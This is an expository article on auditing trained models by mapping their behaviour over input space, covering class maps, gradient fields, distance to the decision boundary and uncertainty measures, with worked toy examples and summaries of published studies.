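# Vector fields and uncertainty maps of model behaviour over input space as auditing tools

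## What the maps show and what an average score leaves out

In a map of model behaviour over input space, each point stands for one complete input to a trained model, and the colour or arrow at that point shows how the model responds to it. Developers usually judge a model by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct answers, and reporting the share it gets right. That score averages over scattered inputs, whereas a map covers a whole region, including the parts where nobody collected data. A map can therefore reveal a patch of bad behaviour that barely changes the average.

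### A model as a function

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns an output. For a medical record, the numbers might be age, weight and blood pressure. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, they are 784 brightness values. The set of all inputs a model could receive is its input space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It typically computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The probability of the predicted class is called the model's confidence.

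Each class occupies a territory, which *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) formally defines as the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class. The territories fill the input space without overlapping, and their edges form the decision boundary. This definition does not refer to data. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) point out in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* that a classifier returns an answer for any point in the space, while the data points sample that space only sparsely.

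If a model has two inputs, a single plot can show its output across the whole input space. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) does this for a classifier that separates two kinds of giant star by temperature and surface gravity. The code computes the probability at every point of a grid, draws its contours and the boundary at probability 0.5, and plots the test stars on top, with the misclassified ones marked. Each test star has a known class, so it checks the model's prediction at that point. The grid also shows the model's output between and beyond the stars, where there are no known answers and a reader has to judge whether the output makes sense.

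An average score can miss behaviour that a map shows. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) uses 600 data points in a plane and maps with a resolution of 1000 by 1000, or over 1,600 displayed inputs per data point. In a corner with no training data, the maps showed class assignments that the paper describes as potentially unintuitive and that no accuracy score on the 600 points could have detected.

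### How an average hides a region

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 cases, and 100 of them fall in a region of input space where it is right only 40% of the time. On the other 9,900 it is right 97% of the time. It gets 40 + 9,603 = 9,643 cases right, an overall accuracy of 96.4%. If the region were no harder than the rest, the score would be 97.0%, but nobody knows in advance to expect that figure, so 96.4% doesn't look unusual. Yet the error rate inside the region is 60%, twenty times the rate outside, and the region accounts for 60 of the 357 errors. The problem is even harder to detect with a smaller test set. Of 1,000 cases, about ten would fall in the region, and random sampling alone would typically shift the overall score by about 0.6 percentage points, as much as the region does.

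A failure region is a connected part of input space where the model is wrong far more often than its average score suggests. Its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often inputs fall there. The 1% in the example is the region's share of the test set, which may differ from its share in use. If that share rose to 20% after release, accuracy would drop to 85.6% without any change to the model.

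In one radiology study, a good average score hid a model's weaker performance on untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of the conditions it detected was pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and the team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had one. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.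 Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients who had already been treated, while the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk. A hip-fracture model in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses, a
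 general problem with measuring performance on small subgroups.

Splitting the test set by recorded attributes such as age, sex or hospital helps only if the failure follows one of them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that in medical imaging it often does not. An algorithm can search for the failing group instead. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, cluster test cases by their content, true labels and the model's predictions, then look for clusters with many errors. (Their "error slice" is a group of data points, not a geometric slice of the kind described below.) In one trial, they trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts from data in which only 2% of the positive images were side views, so that the models would fail on side views. About 30% of all misclassified cases belonged to this planted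 failure. Among the ten top-ranked cases of the best cluster, the share was 62% when the method used image features alone. However, they reported only the best of up to five clusters, which overstates how useful the method would be in an audit, because an auditor who does not know the answer cannot pick the best one.

All such methods rearrange inputs that somebody has already collected. Practitioners know this limitation and work around it by hand. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for testing model behaviour, reports interviews with 18 practitioners, 11 of whom said that people commonly made up their own inputs to probe a model. Drawing a map does this more systematically. An auditor picks a region, generates inputs throughout it and runs the model on all of them.

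### What an audit is here, and what access it needs

An audit here means that someone with stated access to a model looks for failures that matter in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a similar "functional audit", which checks whether a deployed system still performs as intended under real conditions. The word has a broader meaning in AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to outside experts who verify an entire company's safety and security claims, with access to governance records and interviews with staff.

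An auditor's access determines which maps they can draw. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. It calls access to surrounding information, such as documentation and training data, "outside-the-box". A map of predicted classes requires only black-box access. Exact input gradients require access to the internals, though an auditor can approximate the gradients with extra queries. A map of how far each input lies from the training data requires that data, which even white-box access typically leaves out, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Vadlamani and colleagues report that a company's own teams tend to have white-box access, while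 outside researchers are limited to queries.

An auditor may also have too few queries to draw a map. Even a modest map of 300 by 300 pixels takes 90,000. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different resources, none of whom had more than 3,000 queries per model. More queries and a larger auditing model improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access did, but access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the reported answers. None of these auditors drew maps, so the results apply only loosely here, but they suggest that the access an audit needs depends on its purpose. Casper and colleagues add a more basic limit, which is that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely from queries alone. This limit applies to maps too, because a map covers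 only the inputs the auditor chose to try.

### What a map can display

A map can display the model's output, its local sensitivity or its uncertainty. The output is the predicted class or a probability. Local sensitivity is how sharply, and in which direction, the output changes when the input changes slightly, and is usually measured by the input gradient. Uncertainty covers both how unsure the model is of its answer and how poorly its data support that answer, and either can be high while the other is low.

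If the model has only two inputs, the plane of the picture is the input space. For every other model, a function s turns each point p of the picture into a full input. The model runs on s(p), and the resulting value determines the colour of p.

- A slice lets the input vary along two directions and holds everything else fixed.
- A renderer takes two meaningful settings, such as camera angle and brightness, and produces the image they describe.
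- An inverse projection is a fitted function that gives a plausible full input for any point of a plane on which an algorithm has laid out the data.

Whatever the choice, the picture displays the model's behaviour on inputs that s can produce and on no others.

A toy classifier with two inputs makes these ideas concrete. Its probability for class 1 is

p(x1, x2) = sigmoid(4(x1² + x2² − 1)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (This probability always appears with its two inputs, which keeps it apart from the picture point p.) The boundary lies where the probability is 0.5, that is, where x1² + x2² = 1, a circle of radius 1. Inside it the classifier predicts class 0, outside it class 1. Suppose further that all its training data lie within radius 1.5 of the centre.

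| Input | Probability of class 1 | Prediction | Confidence | Within reach of the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.018 | class 0 | 0.982 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | on the boundary | 0.5 | yes |
| (2, 0) | 0.999994 | class 1 | 0.999994 | no |

The classifier's confidence is 0.993 at radius 1.5, where the data end, and keeps rising beyond that, so the classifier is most confident where it has no data. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would contain no inputs from this outer region, so the accuracy score would not reflect how the classifier behaves there. On a map of the square from −2 to 2 in each direction, the region fills 56% of the picture. However, a plain map of the output gives it the same solid colour as the well-supported class 1 inputs just inside radius 1.5, and does not mark where the data end. The map also cannot show whether class 1 is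 the right answer at (2, 0). To find that out, somebody has to obtain real cases from that region and label them.

### Maps over input space and heatmaps over pixels

People often confuse these maps with heatmaps that explain a model's decision about a single image. Grad-CAM++, one of the methods that Machado and colleagues contrast with their own, uses gradients to mark the parts of a photograph on which a classification depended, and lays the colours over the photograph. Both kinds of picture can come from gradients and may look like a rectangle with bright and dark patches, but a point on a heatmap is a location in one image, whereas a point on these maps represents a whole input.

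A heatmap for the 28 by 28 image can have up to 784 cells, one per input number, and all of them concern that one image. In input space the entire image is a single point, so a map of 300 by 300 pixels shows 90,000 complete images that the model has classified. A bright patch on a heatmap may mean that the score for one X-ray depended heavily on the corner where a drain is visible. A patch of unexpected colour on an input-space map means that the model gives an unexpected answer to a whole family of neighbouring X-rays. A heatmap cannot show how far a fault extends over other inputs, so an auditor may well want the map to find a suspicious family and the heatmap to examine one of its members.

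### The older idea of drawing the model among its data

The practice of mapping a model's behaviour over its input space comes from statistics and predates the current interest in auditing. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann called this displaying the model in data space, and contrasted it with the more common approach of plotting quantities the model produces, such as its errors against its predictions. They wanted pictures to show, among other things, whether a model fits uniformly well, or well in some regions and poorly in others. They also observed that almost any model takes values over the whole space, "even where there are no data".

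To map a classifier, they sampled many points from the space, classified each one and coloured it by the result. To show only the boundary, they kept the points where the two highest class probabilities were nearly equal. They tried this on a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries, using three chemical measurements of 178 wines from three grape varieties. The region assigned to one variety fit tightly around its own wines, while another variety got nearly all of the remaining space. A wine unlike any in the collection would therefore most likely get that second label, simply because the classifier had to assign every point to some variety.

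For models with more than two inputs, the statisticians plotted slices through the input space. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, noticed that usually no observations lie exactly on such a slice, so their software also draws the nearby ones, in paler grey the farther away they are. In one of their examples, a fitted model predicted that six-year-old girls who smoked could breathe out more air in one second than those who didn't. The reason was visible in the plot, which showed no six-year-old smokers in the data. Another example compares two models of a power plant's output. Their curves looked quite different except where there were observations nearby, so test cases from that region would have given both models similar scores.

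## Gradient fields and other measures of local sensitivity

A map coloured by predicted class shows where a classifier changes its answer. It doesn't show how abruptly the probability changes on the way there, or which inputs drive the change. For that an auditor needs derivatives. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which a chosen model output changes as each input number changes. For a model f with n inputs it is

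∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2, …, ∂f/∂xn).

The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input is a vector that points in the direction that increases the output fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. Computing the gradient at many input points and drawing the results as arrows or flow lines shows the gradient field.

### From a grid of points to arrows

The toy classifier of the previous section has two inputs, so its arrows can sit directly in its input space. Its probability of class 1 is the sigmoid of a score, z(x1, x2) = 4(x1² + x2² − 1), and its boundary is a circle of radius 1. Drawing its field takes four steps:

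1. Choose an output, here the probability of class 1.
2. Lay a grid over the region, say 20 by 20 points over the square from −2 to 2.
3. Differentiate the output at each of the 400 points.
4. Scale the 400 vectors so that they fit the grid, and draw each as an arrow that starts at its point.

For step 3, calculus gives

∇p(x1, x2) = p(x1, x2) · (1 − p(x1, x2)) · (8x1, 8x2).

Every arrow points straight out from the centre, towards class 1, and the longest ones lie near the circle.

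Software can compute the exact gradient of even a large neural network by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. One backward pass yields all n rates of change at a point. An auditor with only black-box access can estimate the gradient by finite differences, as *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) describes. The auditor raises each input in turn by a small step h and divides the change in the output by h. Every comparison uses the same output at the original point, so estimating the gradient there takes n + 1 queries.

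The accuracy of the estimate depends on the step size. At (1, 0) on the toy classifier, the exact rate is 2. A step of 0.1 gives 1.985, but a step of 0.5 gives 0.99 because the curve flattens within that distance. Very small steps fail if the service rounds its answers. At (2, 0), a service that returns three decimals gives 1.000 for both inputs, so the estimated rate is zero. If the service returns only class labels, the estimate is zero unless the step crosses the boundary.

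With images the cost becomes a serious obstacle. A 28 by 28 image has 784 inputs, so 400 arrows take 314,000 queries. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, instead add random noise to all inputs at once, and estimate the gradient from how the output varies with the noise. They allowed 5,000 queries per image. That is more than finite differences need for a small digit, but about a fiftieth of what they need for a colour photograph with 268,203 inputs. To grade a gradient, they replaced pixels with random values, starting with those the gradient ranked highest, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. On digits the estimates scored 0.852, against 0.845 for exact gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. On photographs they scored 0.729 against 0.856, and a random order of pixels scored 0.743, so the estimates had become useless.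 (When the replacement was a blurred version of the photograph, even the exact gradients did worse than a random order, so the test itself isn't very reliable.)

Step 4 largely determines what a reader sees. The arrow at (1, 0) has length 2, and the one at (2, 0) has length 0.0001. If they are drawn to scale and the first is one centimetre long on paper, the second is half a micrometre. Drawing all arrows at the same length makes every direction visible, but then a negligible sensitivity looks as strong as a large one. Colouring the equal-length arrows by their true length is a safer compromise.

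The direction of a gradient arrow also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 per year of age and by 0.01 per kilogram of weight. If weight is recorded in grams instead, the second rate becomes 0.00001 and the arrow lies almost flat along the age axis, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A common remedy is to measure each input in standard deviations, calculated from the training data.

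### Which output to differentiate

The toy classifier has two natural outputs, its probability and the score before the sigmoid, and their gradients differ greatly.

| Input | Probability of class 1 | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.018 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (8, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0.999994 | (0.0001, 0) | (16, 0) |

The probability field has a ring of long arrows around the boundary and almost nothing farther out, whereas the arrows in the score field keep growing with distance from the centre. The sigmoid causes the difference because it is nearly flat when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A reader of the probability field might conclude that the inputs hardly matter at (2, 0), when they have raised the probability almost to 1.

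That seems to favour the score, but score gradients have a defect of their own. A classifier with several classes computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(f_i) by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens if someone adds the same function a(x) to every score:

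exp(f_i + a) / Σ exp(f_j + a) = exp(a) · exp(f_i) / (exp(a) · Σ exp(f_j)) = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j).

Adding the same function a to every score f_i leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(a) cancels. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇a, and a can be any function. The toy classifier is a two-class softmax with the score 0 for class 0 and z(x1, x2) for class 1. Adding −20x1 to both scores changes the class 1 gradient at (2, 0) from (16, 0) to (−4, 0), so the arrow points the opposite way. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs of one network could produce such a pair of models by chance, and a developer could also do it deliberately.

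The difference between the two scores, f_1 − f_0, avoids both problems. The added function cancels and no sigmoid flattens the result, so the gradient at (2, 0) is (16, 0) whichever function is added. An auditor who sees only probabilities can still recover the difference, because it equals the logarithm of their ratio. At (2, 0), probabilities rounded to six decimals give log(0.999994 / 0.000006) = 12.02, close to the true value of 12. Rounded to three decimals, they are 1.000 and 0.000, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

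In practice, the gradients of single scores are far from arbitrary. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods located the relevant parts of an image better when they used scores than when they used probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this can be explained by reading exp(f_i(x)) as a rough, unscaled estimate of how common the input x is within class i, so that the score gradient points towards more typical members of the class. When they trained networks so that this implied density fitted the real data better, the gradients became more structured and informative, and a worse fit had the opposite effect. The better fit also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% on a task with 100 image classes. If they are right, a score field partly reflects how typical an input is and partly how the model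 separates classes.

### Arrows in a picture of a many-input model

For a model with more than two inputs, the picture shows the function g(p) = f(s(p)), where s turns the picture point p into a full input. The chain rule gives the gradient of g:

∇g(p) = J(p)ᵀ ∇f(s(p)).

Here J(p) is the Jacobian of s, a matrix with n rows and two columns. Each column lists how fast each input number changes as p moves along one axis of the picture. Multiplying the transpose of J(p) by the input gradient gives the arrow's two components, one for each axis.

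The simplest case is a slice, s(p) = x0 + p1·u + p2·v, which starts from an input x0 and moves along two fixed directions u and v. The columns of J are then u and v, and the arrow is (u·∇f, v·∇f). Suppose a three-input model has gradient (1, 2, 10) at some point and the slice runs along the first two inputs. The arrow is (1, 2), with length 2.2, while the full gradient has length 10.2, because the slice leaves out the input with the strongest effect. With more inputs, a picture can usually show an even smaller share of the gradient.

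Because the formula includes J, an arrow can also be long for reasons unrelated to the model. An inverse projection may produce two very different images for neighbouring pixels. The output then changes sharply between them even if the model is not very sensitive to each input number. An auditor can separate the two causes by making a second map of how much s(p) itself changes from one pixel to the next. With a renderer, units matter again, since the arrows combine a rate per degree of camera angle with a rate per step of brightness.

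The formula lets auditors save queries if they only want the two-dimensional arrow. Instead of estimating the n entries of ∇f, they can apply finite differences to g directly, with one query at p and one a small step along each axis. The 400 arrows then take 1,200 queries instead of 314,000, which is within the maximum of 3,000 that Goyal, Cen and Ho allowed their simulated auditors. If a coloured map of the same output already exists, auditors can get the arrows without further queries by subtracting the values of neighbouring pixels.

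### Explanation vectors and where they mislead

The use of a classifier's gradients as a vector field goes back at least to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. To find which features mattered for a particular prediction, they took the gradient of the class probability at that input and called it an explanation vector. With more than two classes, they differentiated the probability that the input does *not* belong to its predicted class, so the vectors in each class's region point away from that class.

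In their first example, the positive class fills a triangle in the plane, and a Gaussian process classifier learns to separate it from its surroundings. Along two edges of the triangle, the gradient arrows run almost parallel to one axis because only one input matters there. Along the hypotenuse and at the corners, both inputs matter. A method that ranks inputs over the whole data set would correctly rank the two as equally important but miss this pattern.

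They drew the field twice. With arrows of true length it looked sensible. With arrows of unit length, those near the edge of the plot pointed away from the triangle, as if the positive class lay somewhere outside the picture. The reason lies in how the classifier computes its probability:

probability of the positive class = Φ(m(x) / √(1 + v(x))).

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, m(x) is the average score at x, and v(x) is the variance of that score. Far from the training data, m returns to 0 and v grows, so the probability returns towards 0.5. Around the triangle the probability is below 0.5, so moving away from all the data raises it. The outward arrows are therefore accurate derivatives of the model, but they come from a lack of data and don't show where positive cases are. They were too short to see in the true-length plot.

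Support vector machines produce a similar fault, but without short arrows to alert the reader. Baehrens and colleagues used an example with two classes in one dimension, each forming a single cluster. The machine's score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training points, so it falls towards zero outside the clusters. If the positive cluster is on the right, the score declines to the right of that cluster, and the arrow there points left, towards the negative class. A reader who took the arrow as the direction in which points become more positive would have it backwards.

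They address this by imitating the classifier with a stand-in that does have probabilities. They label the training points with the classifier's own predictions and place a Gaussian bump on each point. The stand-in's probability for a class at x is the share of the total bump height at x that comes from points with that label. They choose the bump width that minimizes disagreement between the stand-in and the classifier. For a support vector machine that separated handwritten twos from eights, the stand-in gave a different label on 2% of test images. The procedure needs only predicted labels, so it suits an auditor restricted to queries. However, its arrows are gradients of the stand-in, and agreement on labels doesn't guarantee that the slopes match. In another of their examples, narrow bumps left no arrows in the interior of each class, and bumps that were too wide turned some arrows the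 wrong way.

The gradient can also vanish at a point where the inputs matter. In another example, three clusters lie in a row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, but moving left or right soon changes the class. For such points the team used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes nearby. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the probability of leaving the class rises fastest, which is horizontal in this example. The result is a line without an arrowhead, because both ways lead out of the class. At (0, 0) the toy classifier's Hessian has two equal eigenvalues of 0.14, so no direction stands out, as expected at the centre of a circle. If the output is flat around a point, the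 Hessian is also zero and this method fails.

A single odd training point disturbs nearby gradients more than nearby predictions. Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients in a small window around each point to reduce this effect. The window has to stay small, or the average removes the local differences the field is supposed to show.

### Regions where the arrows turn

Averaging the gradient over an entire test set is sometimes harmless. Hechtlinger trained a neural network to judge whether film reviews were positive, with one input per dictionary word, set to 1 if the word occurred and 0 if not. Over 25,000 test reviews, the gradient averaged 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". A linear rule built from these averages agreed with the network on 99.6% of the reviews, so the average gradient would have served almost as well as the full gradient field.

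Averaging the arrows would be useless on the toy classifier, because arrows on opposite sides of the centre cancel. This can also happen with real data. Baehrens and colleagues examined a classifier that separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species using four measurements of each flower. One of these species had smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other had larger ones, so the arrows for petal size pointed in opposite directions in the two groups.

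Their largest study concerned mutagenicity, the capacity of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA, which a candidate drug should not have. They had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in it. A Gaussian process classifier trained on 2,000 compounds reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 on the other 4,512. The team computed the gradient at every test compound and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew tend to make a compound mutagenic, nine ranked near the top, with an average rank of 19. The tenth, which occurred in very few compounds, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to have a protective effect had an average rank of 138.

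Steroids did not follow this pattern. Epoxides, a type of ring containing oxygen, are among the ten harmful substructures. Almost all non-steroids with an epoxide had a positive gradient for it, while almost all steroids with one had a gradient just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, and the model reproduced this finding from test results alone. Aliphatic nitrosamines, another harmful group, also appeared to have less effect in steroids, which the team had not seen reported before.

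In this study, the model was right in the unusual region, but the same comparison could expose a region where it is wrong. An auditor would list the inputs whose effect has a known sign, mark where the gradient has the opposite sign, and ask a specialist whether there is a reason. Two features of the study limit how well this approach generalizes. Someone first had to separate the steroids from the other compounds, because the ranking of averages doesn't show that they differ. Also, a compound contains a whole number of epoxides, but the derivative describes the effect of adding a fraction of one, which is impossible.

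### Distance to the boundary

Following an arrow doesn't always lead to another class. When Baehrens and colleagues altered images of eights in equal steps along their explanation vectors, some of them never turned into twos. The team had kept the original direction throughout, although the gradient changes along the way. If the question is how large a change it takes to alter the prediction, a better measure is the distance to the boundary, the size of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it as

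Δ(x) = the minimum of ‖r‖ over all changes r for which x + r and x fall in different classes,

where ‖r‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of r.

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path from x to the boundary f = 0 is perpendicular to the boundary and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where w is the gradient of f. DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly to a curved score. At each step it approximates the score as linear around the current point, moves to where that approximation reaches zero, and computes a new gradient there. It stops once the class has changed, then lengthens the total move by 2% to make sure the final point is across the boundary.

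At the starting point (2, 0) on the toy classifier, the score is 12 and its gradient has length 16, so the first move is 0.75 inwards. At (1.25, 0) the score is 2.25 and the gradient has length 10, so the second move is 0.225. A third move of 0.025 brings the total to 0.9997, and the true distance is 1. Using the probability minus 0.5 instead of the score would badly overshoot the boundary, with a first move of about 5,086, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at (2, 0).

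When there are several classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to each rival class from the differences between the scores and between their gradients, then moves towards the nearest one. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function to every score, so it cancels out in these differences and doesn't affect the algorithm.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool finds the smallest change that alters the class. Any change it finds alters the class, so its length is an upper limit on the distance to the class boundary, but that limit can be much larger than the true distance. From (0.1, 0) on the toy classifier, the score is −3.96 and the gradient is only 0.8, so the first move has length 4.95. It overshoots the circle and ends the search, although the true distance is 0.9. Searching back along the same line for the point where the class changes would correct the error in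 this case. At (0, 0) the algorithm can't start because the gradient is zero.

On real networks, DeepFool found much smaller changes that were enough to alter an image's predicted class than the fast gradient sign method did. That method, a quicker alternative at the time, takes a single step and uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The team measured each change as a fraction of the length of the image vector. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with the fast gradient sign method. For a small digit classifier, the averages were 0.2 and 1.0. The team had set the step size of the fast gradient sign method so that 90% of images changed class. A map based on that method would have made the two networks look about 25 and 5 times more robust than a map based on DeepFool. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per photograph on a graphics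 card of the time, so a map of 300 by 300 pixels would have taken 20 hours.

In the toy classifier, points at the same distance from the boundary can have very different gradients. Both (0, 0) and (2, 0) are exactly 1 from the boundary, but the score's gradient is zero at the first and 16 at the second. In a model with many inputs, the arrows in a picture show only how the score changes along its two axes, whereas the search for the smallest change covers all n dimensions. A pixel can therefore be far from any boundary drawn in the picture but very close to one in the full input space. Neither measure shows whether the prediction is correct. A short distance is appropriate for an ambiguous input, and a model can be wrong about an input far from any boundary, where a small change would not reveal the error.

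### Sensitivity on scatterplots and in interactive tools

Some researchers have drawn sensitivity on top of the data instead of on a grid. *Flow-based scatterplots for sensitivity analysis* (Chan, Correa and Ma, 2010) addresses the problem that a scatterplot of two variables hides the effect of all the others. It adds to each point the local trend, which is how fast one variable changes with the other near that point. *The Generalized Sensitivity Scatterplot* (Chan, Correa and Ma, 2013) draws these trends as flow lines.

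The toy classifier illustrates why this helps. In a plot of its probability against x1, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both appear at x1 = 1, but the first has a trend of 2 and the second a trend of 0.14. Such a contrast between points in the same column is a sign that some variable outside the plot affects the probability. Unlike a gradient field over input space, flow lines of this kind are drawn on a plot with the output as one axis. They are also available only where there are data points, which avoids arrows in empty regions but leaves those regions unexamined.

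*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, a more recent tool that lets people without programming skills train a model on a table of data and explore its sensitivity. Users can click on a case to see an estimate of how each input contributed to that prediction. For the whole data set, SAInT computes Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input, alone and in combination with others.

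The importance of features for a single case can differ from their importance across the whole data set. In Schuler's example, a model predicts which of the *Titanic*'s passengers survived. Class and sex mattered most for the two passengers she examined, but the global ranking put class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard first, and sex lower. One possible reason is that the tool represents sex by two separate inputs, "female" and "male". A global method that varies them independently would split the effect between them, and would also test the model on passengers who were both or neither. A failure region is usually larger than one case and smaller than the data set, and at that scale a gradient field would add information that neither display provides.

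### Fields that are not gradients

Arrow plots of neural networks don't always show gradient fields, in which flow lines always climb the chosen output and can never return to where they began. *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields* (Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich, 2020) uses arrows to show changes during training. The team recorded the activity of a network's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before its output, for 2,000 images of digits before training and after 1, 3 and 20 passes through the training data. They placed all four sets of results on one plane and drew arrows to show how the images moved across it. One image moved from the middle to a group of twos, then to the ones and finally to the sevens, against the general flow, which marked it as worth inspecting. The length of these arrows doesn't measure how the output would respond to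 a changed input, and the team warns that forcing the four layouts to line up can itself distort the movement.

Autoencoders give rise to a third kind of field. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the input from the code. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) decodes a latent code z, encodes the result again, and draws an arrow from z to the new code, giving the field E(D(z)) − z. Repeating this process often leads to an attractor, a code that maps back to itself and towards which nearby codes move. In autoencoders with very short codes, the decoded attractors closely resembled individual training images, a sign that the model had memorised them.

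This field behaves like a gradient if each round trip brings nearby codes closer together and the model fits its data well. The arrows then point towards codes that are more common in the data. In general, the field need not be a gradient, and the latent space can introduce its own errors. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) trained an autoencoder on points moving around a circle, where the true motion has a rest point at angle zero. The encoder had to cut the circle to map it onto a line, and it cut close to that angle. The rest point was missing from the latent field, and the arrow there pointed steadily in one direction.

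## Maps of model uncertainty

A gradient field shows how a model's output would change if the input changed, while an uncertainty map indicates whether the output is reliable. The map's colours usually represent one of four quantities. These quantities measure different things, so two uncertainty maps of the same model can look completely different.

### Four quantities and what they respond to

The simplest quantity is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

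H(x) = −Σ p_k(x) log2 p_k(x),

where p_k(x) is the probability of class k and the result is in bits. With two classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when each has half. With more classes it carries information that confidence lacks. A ten-class model that splits its probability evenly between two classes has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives 0.5 to one class and spreads the rest over the other nine, its confidence is still 0.5 but its entropy is 2.6 bits. Computing entropy takes only the output probabilities, so black-box access is enough. An entropy map is usually brightest along the decision boundary and often resembles a map of the distance to the boundary.

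Disagreement requires an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, often copies of one network that started from different random weights. Averaging their probabilities gives a combined prediction, whose entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) over the members + disagreement.

Here p_m is the set of probabilities from member m, and p̄ is the average over members. The disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. Suppose one of two members gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. If both members give 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero.

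A map of total entropy would show these two inputs in the same colour, although an auditor should respond to them differently. When ensemble members disagree, the training data don't determine the answer, and more data from that region would probably resolve the disagreement. When they all give 0.5, the classes seem to overlap there, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. An auditor who can only query a deployed model has only one member's predictions and can't separate the two.

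A Gaussian process, the type of classifier in several of Baehrens and colleagues' examples, bases its predictions on how similar an input is to the training inputs. It also supplies a variance. When it predicts a number rather than a class, the variance is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. The vector k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, σ² is the assumed noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data are included, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The training outputs don't appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on whether their outputs contradict one another.

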